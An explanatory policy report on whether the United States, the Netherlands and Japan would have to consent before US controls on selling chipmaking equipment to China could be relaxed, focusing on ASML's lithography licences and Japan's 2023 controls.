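# Allied consent and US offers to relax chipmaking equipment controls on China

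## Who must approve the sale of a chipmaking machine to China

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery, parts and software that factories use to manufacture semiconductors. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted its sale to China, mainly to slow Chinese progress in artificial intelligence and advanced weapons. The Netherlands and Japan, two of the other main suppliers, added their own restrictions in 2023. South Korea and Taiwan also matter because their companies make most of the world's advanced memory chips and contract-made processors.

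Each of these governments runs its own export licensing. An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export, and no government can issue one on another's behalf, so the US government cannot grant a Dutch or Japanese licence. In a bargain with Beijing, such as one in which both countries accept verified limits on AI computing power, the US government can offer relief only from its own controls, by changing a rule, granting licences or choosing not to enforce.

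### The machines and their largest customer

A chip starts as a disc of silicon, and a factory builds the circuit on it in layers. Deposition tools lay down thin films. Lithography machines, or scanners, project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching tools then cut away material following that pattern. Inspection tools look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

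Lithography is the most concentrated part of the business. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the newest chips require. ASML also leads in the older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through water. A factory without EUV can still make advanced chips on immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure requires more etching and deposition. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strongest in deposition, etching and inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them in deposition and etching.

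China buys more chipmaking equipment than any other country. It bought $49.3 billion worth in 2025, out of a world total of $135.1 billion, according to the Japanese industry association SEAJ (2026). That was almost unchanged from 2024, but China's share fell from 42 to 37 percent because Taiwan nearly doubled its spending. China Money Network's *China Leads Growth Surge in Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales* (2026) reports an industry forecast that China will remain the top destination while its growth slows.

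Chinese toolmakers are catching up but still supply a minority of the market. They made roughly 35 percent of the tools installed in Chinese factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment was lower, at about 23 percent, according to a South Korean newspaper report, 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The lower share by value suggests that foreign machines cost more on average. Chinese factories that make older chips can still buy many machines from abroad because export controls aim mostly at advanced chips.

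### Four kinds of control

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has compared the export control laws of the main chip-producing countries. Its paper *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts the controls into four kinds.

- **Lists of goods.** Anyone exporting an item on the list needs a licence. A government may apply the list to all destinations or only to some.
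- **Named buyers.** The main US example is the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura.
- **End uses.** An item that is on no list can still need a licence because of what the customer will do with it. These controls traditionally dealt with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the production of advanced chips in China, which then meant logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips (NAND) with 128 or more layers.
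- **Services.** US citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even when every item involved is foreign.

One shipment can fall under several of these controls at once, and the exporter must then satisfy each of them. In December 2024, for instance, the Commerce Department created an exception that let one Chinese company on the Entity List buy equipment for older chips. The exception removed the Entity List requirement but left the China-wide requirements in place. Relaxing only one control may therefore allow few additional sales.

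The strictness of a licence requirement also depends on how officials review applications, so two countries that list the same machine can treat a Chinese order for it quite differently. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse the licence, which is why Allen and Goldston describe the US policy on advanced AI chips as a ban in practice. Japan reportedly did not adopt such a presumption for its 2023 equipment controls.

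### How US rules reach foreign machines

US export law does not stop at goods that leave American ports. It claims authority over many foreign-made goods too, by two routes.

A foreign direct product rule applies US law to items that a foreign company made using certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose key equipment derives from American technology, even if the items never entered the United States. Each rule specifies a type of product and a destination, buyer or use. The exporter needs a US licence only if the product and its destination, buyer or use both match the rule and no exclusion applies.

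The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and administers these regulations, added two rules of this type for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. One covers specified advanced equipment bound for Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The other covers a wider range of equipment bound for particular factories, which the Bureau marks on the Entity List with a "Footnote 5". The text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), has three ways for a machine to qualify:

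1. The machine is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software.
2. It comes from a plant, or from a major piece of plant equipment, that is the direct product of such technology.
3. It contains something, such as a chip, that came from such a plant.

The third is the broadest by far. Every modern scanner or etching tool contains chips. The Bureau found American tools so common in the world's chip factories that it presumes every chip has passed through at least one. It tells exporters to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rule may apply.

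The other route is the de minimis rule, which counts American content. Ordinarily, a foreign product containing controlled US parts comes under US law only if those parts exceed a set share of its value. For the equipment and destinations in the new rules, the Bureau cut that threshold to zero wherever the machine contains a US-origin chip. Allen and Goldston conclude that "effectively all chips on earth are considered U.S. origin". Strictly, the direct product rules, not the de minimis count, cover chips made abroad on American tools, but the result for a toolmaker is much the same. On paper, the United States can claim jurisdiction over nearly every advanced chipmaking machine that anyone might sell to China.

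### The exemption for 33 countries

In the same document, the Bureau gave up most of that claim for some countries. A company exporting from a country on a special list generally needs no US licence under the new rules, unless it or its parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Bureau reasoned that the listed governments belong to the international export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the key equipment themselves. A country not on the list can get similar treatment under the China-wide rule if it adopts equivalent controls.

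The exemption depends partly on where the goods are shipped from. A Dutch or Japanese company still needs an American licence to ship one category of equipment to a Footnote 5 factory from a third country outside a group of close US partners. Some transfers of that equipment between users inside China also require an American licence.

As of early December 2026, the exemption appears to stand. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), an undated copy on a customs reference site, lists the same 33 countries and cites no amendment after December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued another large chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026. Its summary covers AI chips, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and the factories that make and package processors, and mentions no change for equipment exports from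 the 33 countries. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would again extend US controls over allied equipment if allied governments do not adopt comparable controls.

If the exemption means a Dutch machine already needs no American licence, a US offer to relax controls gives its Chinese buyer nothing new, because the sale depends on a Dutch licence.

### What allied law can and cannot do

Allied governments have much narrower powers than Washington. Allen and Goldston found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that allied versions of the Entity List were weak or missing. The table lists their findings as of March 2025.

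| | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of goods | Yes, including controls specific to China | Yes, with national additions | Yes, with national additions | Yes, with national additions |
| Named buyers | Entity List | None, apart from EU sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Some powers, narrower than the Entity List |
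| End uses | Includes advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons, military uses and cyber-surveillance | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Services | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China | Tied to weapons and military uses | Tied to weapons of mass destruction | Tied to weapons of mass destruction, with separate technology-protection laws |
| Foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rules | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |

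Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea illustrate the bottom row. Tokyo began to require individual licences for several chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, that Japanese companies sold there. The companies moved production to subsidiaries inside South Korea, which the licence requirement did not cover. A World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite attributes this to Japan's lack of a direct product rule.

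Allies can add goods to their own control lists. The European Union cannot order its members to control chipmaking equipment, but Article 9 of its Dual-Use Regulation allows each member to do so for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government relied on that article in 2023. Japan used a 1949 foreign exchange and trade law to require export licences for 23 types of equipment. Allen and Goldston therefore doubt that weak legal powers alone explain why allies trailed Washington, and they give equal weight to political will and enforcement capacity. That seems right, since both governments acted under existing laws.

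The gaps also affect who has to act when controls loosen. If Washington takes a Chinese company off the Entity List, the Netherlands has no matching entry to delete. Washington can also relax its rule on services without allied action. But if an ally has put a machine on its own control list, only that ally can license it, and it can do so without changing any law. EU rules may oblige a member state to require licences for an item, but the state can still approve every application. Dutch officials assess applications case by case under a policy that formally singles out no country.

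All of this happens outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for such controls. The arrangement replaced the Western allies' Cold War export control committee and keeps common lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Every member must agree to add an item, and the chance to add one generally comes once a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable. Russia is a member and, according to the European Commission, has blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The founding document also rules out measures against any particular state or group of states, so a control openly aimed at China could not pass.

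The United States and its partners have worked around Wassenaar by adopting similar national controls in parallel, an approach nicknamed "Wassenaar minus one". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes one American incentive for this, a licence exception that lets certain goods go licence-free to countries with equivalent national controls. Because the arrangement is informal, Russia has no veto over relaxing a purely national control. But there is also no body that could relax the American, Dutch and Japanese controls together in a single vote, so each government would have to act separately.

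### One refusal is enough

A chipmaking machine can be sold to China only if every government with authority over it permits the sale, so any one of them can stop the sale by refusing a licence. Washington can tighten its own controls alone, but if it loosened them, a great many goods would still need another government's permission.

Suppose a Chinese chip factory wants an etching tool that an American company builds in the United States. The Commerce Department controls its export, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have no legal say, so the tool can ship if the department grants a licence.

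The other is a Dutch immersion scanner with American parts. It needs a Dutch licence because its type is on the Dutch control list. The United States could also require a licence because of the chips inside, but it does not do so while the 2024 exemption covers the scanner. Even if the US government scrapped its own equipment controls entirely, the sale would still need Dutch approval. If it withdrew the exemption instead, the sale would need a licence from each government, and either could block it.

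A chip factory needs both etching tools and scanners, so an extra etching tool is of limited use to a factory that has no scanner to pattern the wafers. It may be very useful to one that bought scanners before the allied controls took effect, and factories had months to do so. The Netherlands and Japan announced their controls in March 2023, but the Japanese ones took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of equipment in June and July of that year, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Some Chinese factories could therefore benefit if the US relaxed its controls, even if the Dutch relaxed none of theirs. But their scanners would still need spare parts, software updates and engineers, and a government could refuse to allow that servicing.

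A government's refusal can keep a type of tool from China only if nobody else sells a substitute. ASML has no rival in EUV, so a Dutch refusal is enough to block those machines. Several countries make etching tools, so controls on them work only if all the suppliers' governments join in. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan", or from Korea or Europe. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, had told the Senate in February 2023 that gaps in the allied controls let Dutch and Japanese companies sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Where foreign rivals already sell to China, relaxing US controls might help American toolmakers more than China, because they could win back orders those rivals would otherwise have filled.

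### What counts as allied consent

Allied consent to US relief can mean a legal act, a political endorsement, or a decision not to obstruct it.

The Dutch scanner can be sold to China only if the Dutch government grants a licence or takes the machine off its control list. A diplomatic statement of support is not enough. But the government could quietly approve a few licence applications without declaring support for the bargain behind them.

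Political endorsement means that an ally publicly accepts the policy. No law requires it for the sale of the American etching tool, but Washington has practical reasons to want it. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes that the United States had to persuade Japan to restrict equipment in 2023, over the objections of people in Tokyo who feared retaliation from Beijing and the loss of Chinese customers. Park adds that uncertain American signals, such as the Trump administration's reported divisions over selling Nvidia's AI chips to China, make such cooperation harder to sustain. A government that gave up sales at Washington's request might well resent Washington later trading away its own restrictions, even if that government had always wanted looser controls.

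The Netherlands has withheld its endorsement of the MATCH Act. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026, as quoted in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A few days later the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency and has an interest in quarrels between Western governments, but it drew the second story from Politico, and *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) independently reported the Dutch opposition. Both men were objecting to controls that Washington would impose on them, so we cannot infer from their statements how they would answer an American request to relax controls.

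Not obstructing a sale is the least an ally can be asked to do. The Dutch government cannot veto an American licence for an American etching tool. It could stay silent, or it could obstruct the sale by refusing licences for the scanners that the same factory needs or by lobbying in Washington. It is already lobbying there to get the MATCH Act removed from the annual defence bill.

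## The Netherlands: ASML's licences for lithography machines

The Dutch trade minister decides whether ASML may ship an advanced scanner to China. The minister can normally approve a sale without a vote in parliament or permission from the EU. Since 2019 Dutch governments have mostly used this power to tighten controls, often after American pressure. A US–China bargain might require them to loosen some of these controls.

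### From one lapsed licence to a control list

ASML's EUV machines were already on the EU's list of controlled goods when the company first sold one to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. The Dutch government granted an export licence but let it lapse in 2019, before ASML could deliver. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that the government did this at the last minute and under heavy American pressure. Individual licences now normally run for up to two years, so a minister can stop a delayed sale just by not renewing the licence.

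Chinese chipmakers then turned to immersion DUV machines, which they could still buy without a Dutch licence. In March 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023) that the government would control the most advanced of these too. She promised to propose the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement but thought agreement there unlikely, so she would set up a national list in the meantime. She also mentioned talks with international partners, without naming the United States.

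In June, the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, published the regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). From 1 September 2023, it required a licence from the minister to export the listed equipment. Its legal basis is Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821). Besides the best immersion scanners, it covered several deposition tools and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks.

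Two measurements decide whether an immersion scanner falls under the rule. One is the smallest feature that it can print, which the regulation calculates as follows:

smallest feature = K × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and K is a fixed factor. The Official Journal of the European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) still contains the older entry based on Wassenaar, which sets K at 0.35. An immersion scanner uses light of 193 nanometres and typically has an aperture of 1.35, so the older formula gives about 50 nanometres. This is above the limit of 45 nanometres, so the machine is not controlled. The Dutch set K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres for the same scanner, so it needs a licence if it also meets the second test.

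That test is overlay, which is how accurately the scanner lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Small alignment errors between repeated exposures can ruin the result. The 2023 regulation covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. This group includes ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i scanners, although the regulation does not name models. The explanatory note in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) justifies the extension on the ground that these machines, too, could help make advanced chips with military uses. In 2023 the United States had begun to require American licences for shipments of these models to some Chinese factories. ASML now applied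 to the Dutch government instead, which thereby took back the decision on those shipments.

Another round of controls took effect on 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection tools, more deposition and cleaning equipment, and software for designing DUV masks. It also added equipment that raises the output of a listed scanner by at least 1 percent.

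In November 2025, the EU took over part of the Dutch list. Member states had told the European Commission in May that they all accepted controls on items that Wassenaar had not adopted, according to the European Commission (2025). The new EU list came into force on 15 November and includes immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. The EU slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* use ASML's DUV equipment as their example of the new lithography controls. The Dutch government then removed the immersion scanners on the EU list from its national list but kept the 1970i and 1980i class there (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025).

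No Dutch measure published in 2026 appears to have changed which scanners need a licence. A March decision in the Staatscourant (2026) adjusted Dutch general export licences after the November change and excluded Georgia and Kyrgyzstan from one covering information-security goods.

| Type of machine | Source of the licence requirement | Who could remove the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | EU list, based on Wassenaar | The Commission, once Wassenaar members agree |
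| Immersion DUV, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Dutch list from September 2023, EU list since November 2025 | The Commission, with the member states' support |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch list since September 2024 | The Dutch trade minister |
| Older or less accurate DUV | On neither list; a licence may still be necessary for weapons or military uses | No general requirement to remove |

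### Who decides, and on what test

ASML files its licence applications with Dutch Customs, and the trade minister decides on them. The company must identify the recipient, the end user and the final destination, and Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the customer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy, though by then the machine may be in China.

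The Dutch government still makes these licensing decisions after the move to the EU list. EU Regulation 2021/821, which Respectus' *EU* (2024) reproduces, assigns them to the authorities of the country where the exporter is established. Those authorities must weigh all relevant considerations, including international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, and the risk that the goods end up with someone other than the intended recipient.

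Schreinemacher's letter sets out a more specific Dutch test for chip technology. Officials judge each application against three aims:

1. keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military systems and weapons of mass destruction
2. avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies in the long term
3. preserving Dutch technological leadership.

Dutch authorities decide on each licence by looking at the machine, what it can do, who will use it and which country it is going to. The policy is formally country-neutral, but because the destination matters, a Chinese buyer may get a different decision from a Taiwanese one.

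Reinette Klever, trade minister in 2024, told two MPs that security interests weighed most heavily in the design of the policy (Kamminga, Martens-America and Klever, *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)*, 2024). She added that the government was controlling exports, not restricting them, which is true only if it grants some of the licences. In May 2026, Sjoerdsma, the current minister, called national security decisive (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026).

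The Dutch government assesses licence applications case by case, which makes it awkward to write Dutch licences into a US–China agreement. The minister could signal a willingness to approve more sales, but could hardly guarantee a number of scanners before officials had seen the applications and knew who would use the machines. The government expected 24 applications when the 2023 rules took effect and about 20 a year after that, for all destinations and all the listed equipment. For the class of equipment it added in 2024, it expected nine applications at first and then five a year. Because there are so few decisions, a change of attitude in one ministry could allow a lot more trade without any change to the law.

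### Spare parts, software and engineers

A scanner needs regular maintenance, and Dutch and EU rules treat the parts, the software and the engineer's work differently.

Both lists cover components and accessories "specially designed" for the controlled scanners, so ASML needs a licence to export them. It does not need one under these entries for an ordinary bolt or cable. Both lists also cover software specially designed for using the scanners, which can include updates.

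The Dutch list covers technology necessary for the "use" of the 1970i and 1980i class, which in EU export law includes maintenance and repair. The EU entry that replaced the Dutch one for the more accurate scanners covers technology for developing or producing them, but not for using them. The control on maintenance know-how for those machines therefore appears to have ended in November 2025. This was probably a drafting error, since the explanation in the Staatscourant describes the scope of the controls as unchanged.

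Engineers generally need no separate licence to repair a machine. Article 8 of the EU regulation requires one for technical assistance mainly when the provider knows, or the authorities have warned, that the machine is for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Even then, the article exempts the minimum work necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine that has an export licence. The exemption does not cover a scanner that reached China before its type was on any control list, because it has no such licence, but repairs to it would still need a licence only if its owner planned one of those uses.

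This gives the Dutch government a good deal of control over servicing without banning it outright. An engineer may be free to travel but unable to finish the repair if the minister refuses a licence for the replacement part. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens. When MPs asked Klever how many licences were in force for parts for machines in China, and how many would expire that year, she declined to discuss individual licences for specific destinations.

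### Permitting more servicing

ASML already services machines in China, and IO+ puts the revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, presumably a year. For ASML to do more servicing, the ministry would have to approve applications it now refuses or delays, or allow work beyond keeping the machines running.

Existing rules would be enough to allow ordinary maintenance. ASML would apply for licences for the parts and software, and the minister would grant them. The minister could speed this up with a global licence, which lets one exporter send a category of goods to several named customers. ASML would normally have to run an internal compliance programme to use it.

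Upgrades are more sensitive because they increase what a Chinese factory can produce. The Dutch list includes equipment that increases a controlled scanner's output by 1 percent or more. The minister could license individual upgrades or delete that entry.

Another EU country can sometimes block a Dutch licence. If ASML applies for an individual licence for a part that is in Germany, for example, the Dutch authorities must consult the German authorities and are bound by any objection. Germany has ten working days to object, or up to 30 in exceptional cases. The regulation does not require this consultation for global licences.

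### Permitting more immersion scanners

Controls on the 1970i and 1980i class are the easiest to relax, because the class is only on the Dutch list. The minister could approve more licences, or remove the class from the list with a ministerial regulation. The government would publish the change in the gazette and notify the Commission and the other member states, but would not need their approval. It could also act quickly, since the 2024 regulation that added these scanners took effect the day after its publication.

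The minister can still approve individual sales of the more accurate immersion scanners but can no longer abolish the licence requirement, because only the Commission can take the scanners off the EU list. The Commission would first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would then have two months to object. The 2025 list went through the same procedure, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The Commission adopted that list on 8 September and published it on 14 November.

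Reaching political agreement to remove the scanners from the list would probably take longer than the formal procedure. The Commission must keep the list in line with commitments the member states have accepted, and in 2025 all 27 accepted the commitment to control these scanners. As long as they stand by it, the Commission seems to have no basis for removing the scanners. If the Dutch government wanted to allow more sales to China, it would almost certainly do so by granting licences.

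### Permitting EUV

A single licence would also be legally enough to send an EUV machine to China. ASML would have to find a customer and file an application, and the minister would have to approve it, reversing the outcome of 2019. The minister could do this without taking EUV off the control list. Removing it is not realistic, because the entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where the United States and Russia would both have to agree.

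An EUV scanner would not be much use alone. EUV masks, their pellicles and the software that designs mask patterns have their own entries on the EU list, as do parts and software for the scanner. A Chinese factory would need a steady supply of these for years, so the Dutch government would in effect decide again each time a licence ran out. Ministers might see that as a safeguard, but a Chinese chipmaker investing billions of euros in an EUV factory might see it as a reason not to rely on the offer.

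### The part of parliament and the EU

Neither these licences nor changes to the national list need a parliamentary vote. When Schreinemacher set up the list in 2023, she informed parliament but did not ask it to pass a law. MPs can still question the minister, call a debate and adopt motions, and as a last resort a majority can force a minister to resign. But because the government does not comment on individual licences, MPs might learn of a controversial sale only after the minister had approved it.

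Recent parliamentary questions suggest that some MPs would welcome relief from export controls. Two MPs from the liberal VVD pressed Klever in 2024 on what further restrictions would mean for ASML, and Hoogeveen, of the right-wing JA21, asked in 2026 how the MATCH Act would affect the company and its suppliers. These are only three MPs from two parties, and none asked the minister to allow EUV sales to China.

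Other EU governments have little formal power over a Dutch licence. A government that thinks a sale would harm its essential security interests can ask the Netherlands to refuse it, and the two must then consult each other for up to ten working days. The Dutch authorities must also consult any member state that has already refused an essentially identical sale. In both cases, the Netherlands makes the final decision.

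The Dutch government may find it harder politically to ignore its European neighbours. It has spent years asking for closer European coordination on export controls, and it is now working with Brussels against the MATCH Act. A surprise EUV licence would undercut that campaign.

### The 2026 allegation that EUV technology reached China

EUV sales became a more sensitive issue on 19 June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that US officials had told ASML they were concerned China might have one of its top machines. Hoogeveen asked the government whether it had known of the allegation, whether the US had shared any evidence, and whether there was reason to believe it.

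Sjoerdsma replied on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He wrote that the Dutch authorities act when they find grounds for enforcement, and that they had found none at the time. He refused to discuss publicly any contacts with companies or other governments, including whether anyone had shared information. He also agreed with Hoogeveen that unproven allegations and foreign pressure must not steer Dutch export controls. ASML had said that it was fully committed to following the rules and had denied earlier rumours.

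Sjoerdsma said only that the authorities had no cause to act, not that the allegation was false, so it remains unresolved. The American concern does not amount to a claim that ASML sold the machine, although the title of Hoogeveen's questions describes it that way. EUV technology could in principle have reached China through a third party or as parts.

Even unproven, the allegation makes an EUV licence harder to grant. If Washington asked for one as part of a bargain, the Dutch minister would have to openly approve what American officials had worried about a few months earlier. If the allegation proved true, some people would argue that a ban on EUV sales now protected less, although one machine would not give China a supply of them or the parts and service they need.

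### What ASML earns in China

ASML's Chinese sales grew quickly after the United States introduced its controls in October 2022. They were about €2.9 billion that year, or 14 percent of revenue, according to the company's annual reports. They rose to €7.3 billion (26 percent) in 2023 and €10.2 billion (36 percent) in 2024. Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma give a share of 33 percent for 2025, though this may count only machine sales. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* that ASML expects a share of about 20 percent for 2026.

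Much of this business was in older machines. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 DUV machines are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. Huawei's Ascend AI chips come from factories that use such machines. Servicing them is also valuable to ASML as a source of income and to China because it keeps production going.

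The drop in China's share of ASML's sales to 20 percent overstates the decline in its business there, because its sales elsewhere have grown. Demand for AI lifted total sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and net profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion. If China accounted for a fifth of that quarter's sales, ASML sold about €2.3 billion there. IO+ reports that the MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk.

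### Why the Dutch might agree, and why they might refuse

Money is an obvious reason to welcome relief, but a weaker one than it was in 2024, because ASML can prosper without more orders from China while the rest of the world is buying so much. That reason would be stronger if the AI boom slowed. Servicing is a steadier reason, because it brings in revenue every year and keeps ASML in touch with customers who might otherwise learn to do without it. Critics of the MATCH Act argue that without maintenance, Chinese chipmakers would take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have.

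The Dutch government also wants to make its own decisions on export controls. Some Dutch critics think it has given in to US pressure for years while American companies keep getting exemptions. Nvidia, for example, received permission to sell advanced chips to China in return for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. If the United States loosened its rules further, Dutch ministers would find it hard to explain why ASML should keep giving up sales. Relaxing the controls on ASML would also lower the risk of Chinese retaliation, which the Netherlands has already experienced in the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there.

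Sjoerdsma's position that each country is responsible for its own export controls could also lead him to refuse an American request to relax them. The Netherlands would want a say in the deal before the United States offered China anything that required a Dutch licence.

In the notes to the 2023 regulation, the government also gave security reasons for its controls, warning that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to military systems and weapons of mass destruction, and that uncontrolled exports could harm the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies. These reasons do not mention American wishes, so they would still apply if Washington changed its mind. Verified limits on AI computing would address only part of this concern, because a chip made on a Dutch scanner could also go into a missile or a radar. Officials would also need some confidence about where the chips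 ended up.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market. Critics of tighter controls fear that Chinese companies will develop their own machines faster if they cannot buy or maintain foreign ones. Both fears matter under the Dutch test, which requires officials to consider technological leadership. Which risk is greater probably depends on the machine. China has had immersion scanners to study for years, so its engineers would learn little from a few more. They could learn much more from a first EUV machine, sold openly with training and support.

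Dutch dependence on the United States is the hardest factor to weigh, because it can push the government in either direction. ASML makes light sources for its scanners in California, and its machines contain chips over which the United States claims jurisdiction, so a Dutch government would find it difficult to refuse an American president who wanted to relax the controls. But the MATCH Act has sponsors from both parties, and many of them would oppose new sales. If the minister approved sales to please the White House, Congress could later punish ASML, so a cautious minister would want more than a private assurance from the administration.

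The Dutch government would probably agree readily to continued servicing, and perhaps to more sales of 1970i- and 1980i-class machines to customers it trusted. It has the legal power to allow both alone, and the security risk is lower because China already has many such machines. An EUV licence is much less likely. The government has kept EUV machines from China since 2019, and the minister would have to explain why they no longer posed the risks it had described. American approval would not be a sufficient reason.

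## Japan: Tokyo Electron and the 2023 equipment controls

A Dutch scanner is little use without machines to coat the wafer before exposure and to develop, etch and clean it afterwards. Japanese companies make many of those machines, and Japan's Nikon also makes immersion scanners. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) decides whether the most advanced Japanese equipment may go to China and, like the Dutch trade minister, can approve a sale without a vote in parliament.

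### The law and the 23 items

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get METI's permission for certain goods and technologies. A Cabinet order under the Act sets out the broad categories, and a METI ordinance specifies the technical details. The Cabinet order already had a category for chipmaking equipment, so in 2023 METI had to amend only its own ordinance (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). The amendment raised the number of controlled types of equipment from 10 to 33 and took effect on 23 July 2023.

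The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* sorts the 23 new items by process. The table's examples come from METI's proposal, as Nakagawa and colleagues summarise it.

| Process | New items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools for laying down tungsten or ruthenium; tools for the reflective layers of EUV masks |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; machines that coat wafers for EUV exposure; EUV pellicles |
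| Etching | 3 | Tools for cutting holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide |
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove copper oxide before copper goes on |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Certain tools that heat wafers in a vacuum |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools for checking EUV masks |

The scanner entry uses the same formula for the smallest feature as the Dutch entry, so it covers only scanners with a numerical aperture of at least 1.07. The numerical aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so the entry covers immersion scanners but not the older dry ones. Because the proposed text has no overlay test, METI controlled the less accurate immersion scanners a year before the Dutch government did.

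Five of the 23 items, including pellicles and mask inspection tools, are specific to EUV. A Chinese factory has little use for them unless it obtains an EUV scanner or a Chinese company builds one. If the Dutch government ever licensed an EUV scanner, the buyer would probably also need METI's approval for some of the supporting equipment.

METI has continued to add technologies to its controls. In April 2024 it proposed requiring licences for four more, including scanning electron microscopes for analysing chips and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current.

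### Why the rule does not mention China

CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that Japan's 2023 rule applies to exports to every country. The government's stated purpose was international peace and security, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023). The government also denied that it was aligning with the American measures, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*.

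Few observers believed the rule was really neutral. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) says in its headline that the rule was drawn up with exports to China in mind, and reports that Washington had asked Japan and the Netherlands to follow US controls. A neutral rule probably suited Tokyo because it gave Beijing less to object to.

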